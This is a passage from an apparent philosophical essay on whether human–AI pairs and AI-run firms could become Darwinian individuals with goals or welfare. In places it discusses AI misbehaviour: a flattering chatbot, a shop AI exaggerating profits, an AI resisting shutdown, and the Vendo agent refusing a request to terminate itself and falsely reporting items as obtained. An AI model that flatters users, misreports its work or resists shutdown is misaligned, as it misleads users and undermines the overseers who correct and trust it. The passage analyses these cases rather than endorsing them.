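Frequent use alone does not raise the level. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but it is still an external aid. For the strongest level, Shi would want evidence that the person's recollections change the AI's records and that those records measurably change what the person later remembers or infers. The shared material should also affect other activities, such as planning, and the person should still be able to correct it.

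A long-married couple might pass much of this test, since each revises the other's memories and both rely on those memories when making plans. Few people would conclude that the couple has one mind, so passing would show that a human–AI pair is closely integrated rather than that it is a new cognitive individual. List's definition of an agent is easier to meet. A person and an AI that planned a research project through an agreed procedure might count as a group agent long before they reached Shi's highest level.

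In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) map human–AI pairs by how complex the AI is, how much the partners exchange and how much control the human keeps. At one extreme, a robot vacuum cleaner is simply an instrument. A person and a language model working together form a cooperative pair, which lasts only while their goals overlap. In the most tightly integrated pairs, perception and decisions are distributed across both partners. Tight integration can make the pair more robust if the human can still monitor and correct the AI. Otherwise, it can amplify mistakes, as when an isolated person becomes attached to a chatbot that constantly praises and agrees with them.

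Solé and colleagues compare the present relationship between humans and AI to Lamarckian evolution, because people adapt to AI and these changes feed into later systems through training. If AI gained genuine agency and evolved autonomously, they think the process could become Darwinian, and human–AI pairs might become a new unit of selection. They add that a stable individual would also need ways to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict.

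Their mathematical model, however, follows memes, which are phrases, stories and other pieces of information that people and language models copy. If *x* is a meme's share of all the memes in circulation, then

change in *x* per unit of time = *x*(*f* − mean *f*) + gains from mutation − losses to mutation

Here *f* is how well the meme spreads. If the population average of *f* is 1, a phrase with a 10 per cent share and an *f* of 1.2 gains 2 percentage points per unit of time, before mutation. The model also assumes that people are influenced mostly by recent memes, while language models retain old ones for longer. It could help explain how AI changes the spread of ideas, but only memes reproduce in it. The equation would work equally well if no person used the same AI twice, so it doesn't support the idea that selection acts on human-AI pairs.

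If a pair did become a unit of selection, it would have an evolutionary interest in leaving more pairs like itself. It might also have goals, if its two members formed them together. But there is no reason in these proposals to think it would have a welfare beyond that of the human and, if AI systems can have welfare, of the AI. An AI that steered its user into having more children than the user wanted would serve the pair's evolutionary interest but make the user worse off.

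## AI inside firms and other institutions

Selection on human–AI pairs would be slow, because people take about 25 years to produce a new generation. A business can open a branch within months, so businesses that contain AI might evolve much faster. The main obstacle is inheritance, because businesses differ and compete but few have offspring that resemble them.

### Why firms seldom reproduce

The essayist Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that the business world would look completely different if firms evolved. Some firms are much more efficient than others, and the differences persist. If an efficient firm could clone itself, its descendants would take over one industry after another, until even more efficient mutants replaced them. In practice, large firms tend to become sluggish, and their new divisions may lack whatever made the parent successful. On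 Gwern's account, firms vary and undergo selection but do not replicate, because they consist of people, who cannot be copied.

Restaurant chains are a partial exception. They open thousands of similar outlets by giving each the same manual, suppliers and training. But the head office, rather than an existing outlet, usually founds each new one. A chain is therefore more like an aspen sending up shoots from its roots than like a population of parents and offspring.

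Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, treats inheritance between firms as weak. Firms sometimes spin off new ones, and the parent's character influences them, but much of that character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied. Suppose a firm's profit margin is 10 percentage points above average and each new firm keeps half of its parent's advantage. After four generations, 0.6 points are left. If each new firm kept 95 per cent, 8.1 points would be left.

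DNA is copied far more accurately than either, with about one error per 100 million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has time to spread through a population, which takes about 768 generations on Yudkowsky's figures. Other genes can then build on it. Even if firms had always copied themselves perfectly, they would have had time for ten generations at most.

Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are better than average. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that burned out early. Stars do not pass on their longevity, so nobody expects them to evolve complicated organs for burning longer. On this view, people designed most of the complicated features of firms, and bankruptcy contributed only a little.

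### Routines that a firm can copy

AI could give firms the inheritance they lack. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes a business that stores its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people, and the resulting business would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the businesses that most reliably produced others like themselves.

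Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. In such an organisation, or RACIO, people and AI agents work together like colleagues. Most organisations seldom replicate because training people and transferring a structure costs so much. AI agents can learn from the people they work with, and copying the agents also copies much of the organisation's knowledge, so a new organisation has to recruit and train people only for the remaining jobs. RACIOs are subject to selection because those that earn too little cannot afford to found others.

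Schönfeldt describes these results as preliminary and theoretical, and they do not rest on data from real firms. The two accounts are not independent, because Schönfeldt builds on Rainey's work and Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures might support a transition.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) separately reached a similar conclusion, starting from Gwern's question about why firms don't clone themselves. Patel imagines firms in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do almost anything a person can. Such a firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team whose skills fit together, and use the copies as the template for "a new descendant organization". Patel is 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

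Patel also predicts that a central AI would send out specialised copies of itself and then absorb what they had learned, which would make natural selection among firms less likely. Such a firm might improve very quickly, but its parts would not form separate lines of descent, so it would be growing and learning rather than reproducing. Patel asks whether one firm might take over the whole economy, since copying a good team would be cheaper than paying another company, but thinks this is avoidable, partly because firms need market profits and losses to judge whether their plans work. If it did happen, there would be no population of firms for selection to act on.

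Surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that many firms use AI agents but few have reorganised around them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. In *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026), 79 per cent of respondents had agents in production, but only 20 per cent used them broadly and consistently, and 9 per cent had finished changing how they operate. In *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026), 48 per cent of executives said that agents act across workflows, while 75 per cent reported delays from governance, risk or compliance. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov,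 Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives published earlier in the year, found that nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Even a firm that uses agents in every department may be unable to found another firm by copying them.

### A branch that starts from a copy

Suppose a bicycle repair firm has an AI system that orders parts, sets prices, plans shifts, and hires and trains mechanics. The firm copies the system to another city, where the copy rents a shop and recruits ten people.

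The company Andon Labs already lets AI agents make the business decisions in some shops and cafés, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. When a café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. But Andon Labs set up these businesses itself, so none of them is the offspring of another.

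The AI system and the human staff do very differently on the tests of a Darwinian individual.

| Test | AI system | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between branches | Yes, if copies can come to differ | Yes |
| Heredity | Strong | Weak |
| Bottleneck | Yes, a single copy | No |
| Reproductive specialisation | Yes, if new branches start only from a reserved copy | No |
| Integration | High | Partial |
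| Little conflict | Uncertain | No |

AI makes the biggest difference to heredity. Suppose five of ten repair firms guarantee their work. Customers like the guarantee, so these five open three branches each, while the others open one each. If every branch copies its parent's policy, 15 of the 20 branches offer a guarantee, and the policy's share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If only four in five branches in each group keep their parent's policy, the share rises to 65 per cent. If new managers choose a policy at random with equal odds, the expected share stays at 50 per cent, however successful the guarantee was.

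Copying can also be too exact for selection, which would have no differences to act on if all ten firms used the same system with the same settings. Yudkowsky makes this point about tiny self-copying machines, which would hardly evolve if encryption made every altered set of instructions useless. The branches could come to differ by learning from their own customers, but learning would also weaken heredity, as it would for an AI that parents pass to a child.

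Every AI agent in the branch comes from one copy, a bottleneck as narrow as a fertilised egg, so a change in that copy can affect all of them. The mechanics, by contrast, are hired locally, and most have never met anyone who works for the parent firm.

Reproductive specialisation depends on which copies the firm allows to found new branches. The firm could reserve one version for founding branches and never copy the versions that run existing ones. The reserved version would work like a germ line, and a bad habit learned by one branch's system would disappear when that branch closed. But if head office held the only reserved version, the branches could not reproduce on their own, and the reproducing unit would be the whole chain. To be an individual, a branch would need its own reserved version. It would also have to be able to fail, because a branch whose losses head office always covers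 is still part of its parent.

The shop is fairly well integrated, since the mechanics rely on the system for parts and customers, and the system needs them to repair bicycles. Both also depend on landlords, computing companies and commercial law. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the branch would be largely a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus.

Patel expects little conflict among the AI workers, because copies would not pursue private aims as employees do. This is plausible for the same reason the cells of a body mostly cooperate, but it assumes the original shared the firm's aims. If it didn't, every copy would have the same fault. Patel also expects conflict between managers and shareholders to worsen, because AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do today.

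### Staff who can leave

The mechanics want good wages and reasonable hours, which the firm often prefers not to provide. This conflict differs from conflict among cells because the mechanics can resign. A mechanic whose branch closes can find another job, and her children's lives do not depend on the firm's survival. She can also take what she knows to a competitor, so the firm's methods spread outside its own line of descent. Being able to leave gives her some bargaining power, though less if every other employer uses the same system.

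Rainey (2026) predicts that such firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. This could change a workforce within months, but it would change the human population through natural selection only if it also affected how many children people had. Schönfeldt argues that belonging to a successful organisation would increase its members' fitness. This fits the AI agents better than the people, because a successful firm may make more copies of its AI, but a better-paid mechanic will not necessarily have more children.

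In earlier transitions, the members often became simpler. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that intelligent members may be more useful but simple ones are easier to control. A firm faces a similar trade-off when it designs jobs. If the AI makes all the decisions, the firm may prefer mechanics who only follow instructions. This simplifies the job but not the mechanics, who can still do complex things outside work, such as running a chess club.

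The mechanics are therefore more like the gut microbes that an elephant calf picks up from its surroundings than like cells. A branch needs mechanics, but each new branch has to acquire its own, and they belong to other lines of descent. If branches became a Darwinian population, the AI system with its stored routines would be what reproduced. It would be a new kind of Darwinian individual, but it would not unite humans and AI. This comes closest to the route on which AI lineages reproduce separately and form partnerships with people.

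Schönfeldt thinks political and faith-based organisations might evolve in the same way where resources are limited. A religious community might come closer to uniting humans and AI than a firm would, because children often join their parents' religion. If a congregation split whenever it became too large, and each half took its families and a copy of the AI that advises them, people and AI would pass to the daughter congregation together. Converts and people who left would weaken this inheritance, as migration between states does. Courts and ministries are much less likely candidates, because they rarely compete with others of their kind and do not found new ones.

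### What the firm would have an interest in

A firm that reproduced would have an evolutionary interest in leaving more firms like itself, which may differ from what its owners want. Suppose a repair shop and all its descendants each earn $60,000 a year and spend it all on opening new shops, which cost $120,000 each. The number of shops doubles every two years, reaching 32 after ten years. Another shop earns $100,000 a year and pays it all to its owners, who receive $1 million over the same period. Selection would favour the first policy, even though it gives the owners more shops but no income.

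The firm could also have goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that agency can be supported by biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in organisations. On this view, a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures. List expects new technology to blur the boundaries between these kinds of hardware. The repair shop would combine electronic and social hardware, and it could be one agent if the combination formed goals and judgements and acted on them.

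A firm with no people in it could still be a group agent. Several AI systems with different information could settle questions by an agreed procedure, much as a panel of judges does. But if a single AI made every decision, the firm's goals would be that AI's goals, and there would be no need to attribute them to a group.

A firm with goals can have responsibilities without having welfare. List proposes that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the relevant information and controls its choices. In high-stakes settings, List would allow autonomous AI only if the system met these conditions or its legal representatives took full responsibility. Regulators also face the problem that AI systems can be copied. If a court closes a branch because its system cheated customers, other branches may still be running the same system, so penalising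 one branch would not be enough.

List treats the rights of AI systems, like those of companies, as justified only by how those rights benefit others. On this view, a firm could own property and face lawsuits even if nothing was ever good or bad for the firm itself.

### The welfare of a firm without people

Under Takahashi's weaker consciousness requirement, a firm with no human members could have welfare only if the firm itself was capable of consciousness or some of its AI systems had welfare. The table compares this view with two others.

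| View of welfare | Firm whose AI systems have no experiences | Firm whose AI systems are conscious and have welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Only conscious things have welfare | None, unless the firm itself is conscious | None, unless the firm itself is conscious |
| Weaker requirement, with the desire theory | None, unless the firm itself is conscious | Yes, if the firm has goals of its own |
| Desire theory with no consciousness requirement | Yes, if the firm has goals of its own | Yes, if the firm has goals of its own |

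The weaker requirement has an odd consequence. Suppose a firm replaces its 50 employees one at a time with unconscious AI systems, while its goals and procedures stay the same. On the desire theory, the firm's welfare could rise and fall with its success until the last person left, and then it would have no welfare, even if that person was a part-time cleaner with no influence on the firm's decisions. Takahashi could require the conscious members to help form the firm's goals, but the firm would then lose its welfare when the last human manager left, even if the AI replacement made the same decisions.

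Who counts as a member also matters. If shareholders are parts of a company, a company without human staff may still meet the requirement because people own it. But owning shares seems too remote a connection to make profits good for the company itself, especially when people hold the shares through a pension fund without knowing it.

An automated firm might be conscious as a whole even if List is right that human companies are too loosely connected to be. Patel's AI workers would exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting everything into words, and this might connect them much more closely than human colleagues. However, List's 2021 article ties consciousness to physical conditions, particularly the dense feedback in a mammal's cortex. Conventional computers lack these conditions, no matter how closely their software is connected. List thinks computers built more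 like brains might have the potential to be conscious, though this was still very hypothetical in 2021. On that account, an individual AI worker is a better candidate for consciousness than the firm.

Some philosophers argue that AI agents could have welfare without consciousness, because satisfied desires or achievements are enough. Veit rejects this view in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replying that the arguments for it do not show that consciousness is unnecessary, and that they have stranger implications than the consciousness requirement does.

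If a collective can have interests without consciousness, neighbours who form several associations to get their road repaired would create several new subjects whose interests count. Copying AI systems would make this problem much worse. A firm that opened a thousand AI-run branches, each with its own goals, would create a thousand new subjects whose success mattered, even if no person gained anything and no AI felt anything. This is a good reason to keep some form of consciousness requirement, though it does not prove that one is true.

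### AI as a sterile worker

An AI system that runs a shop and is never copied resembles a sterile worker bee, whose evolutionary interest lies in its relatives' reproduction. The system's profits pay for new copies of the version it was copied from, which the firm keeps in reserve. If firms with better versions founded more branches, the system's work would help its design spread, even if the firm replaced the shop's system with a fresh copy every week.

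The comparison fails if competing firms rent the same AI model. When one firm drives another out of business, it may take over the loser's customers and run more copies of the model, so the total number of copies hardly changes. The model's spread then depends on the developer's sales, not on which firm wins. In biological terms, the firms do not differ in this component, so relatedness for it is zero. Only firm-specific parts, such as records, instructions and customised settings, would share that firm's fate.

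Where the comparison holds, a conflict like egg-laying by workers could also arise. Suppose head office regularly updates the reserved version with settings from the most profitable shops. If one shop's system exaggerated the shop's profits, its settings could be copied in place of better ones. Audits would serve the same purpose as egg-eating in a bee colony. Settings that led to exaggeration would become more common because the firm copied them more often. This would not require the system to want descendants, just as egg-laying does not require worker bees to want them.

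If bees can feel pain, dying for the colony may be bad for a worker bee. An AI system's work could keep a firm going for decades, but if the system has no experiences, and welfare requires them, being deleted is not bad for it.

An AI system that aims only at its firm's success might still try to avoid being switched off, because it could not earn profits for the firm after that. It would be protecting itself only as a means to that goal. If a better system became available, it would help to install its replacement, while a system that also aimed at its own survival would resist even though the firm would lose money. On the desire theory that does not require consciousness, a goal of surviving would be enough to give the system a stake in survival. On the other views, having that goal would not show that deletion was bad for it.

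### A tool, an employee or a part

The AI in today's firms is most simply described as a tool that people use. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave its AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. People chose the goal, supplied the money and took on the legal obligations.

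Luna also resembles an employee because it makes decisions within a job that somebody else defined. But employees have lives outside work and can resign, so a firm has to offer them something in return. Luna cannot take a better job, and there is no evidence that it would benefit from one.

Before a conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for the event. According to Lichtenberg, one of them asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson smiled and mentioned a possible instinct for self-preservation. But the refusal could have been ordinary caution about whose orders to follow, since the journalists were trying to break Vendo and the request did not come from the company that ran it. Vendo also refused to buy firearms or to obey a forged letter on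 hotel notepaper. It lost track of orders and noted that it had obtained things when it hadn't, which looks more like an overloaded system than one pursuing a hidden aim.

Different evidence would be needed for each kind of interest:

- **Evolutionary interest:** Daughter firms resemble their parents more than they resemble other firms, over several generations. Features of the AI become more common because firms with those features found more firms, and not merely because developers or owners prefer them.
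- **Goals of its own:** The AI repeatedly resists replacement by people with the authority to replace it, even when the replacement would help the firm.
- **Welfare:** There is good evidence that the AI has experiences that are good or bad for it, or a convincing argument that welfare does not require experiences.

An AI could meet the first test and still be a tool. An obedient AI could become an inherited part of a firm, as the fungus is of a leafcutter ant colony, and the firm could evolve as a unit even if the AI only ever had goals that its owners gave it.
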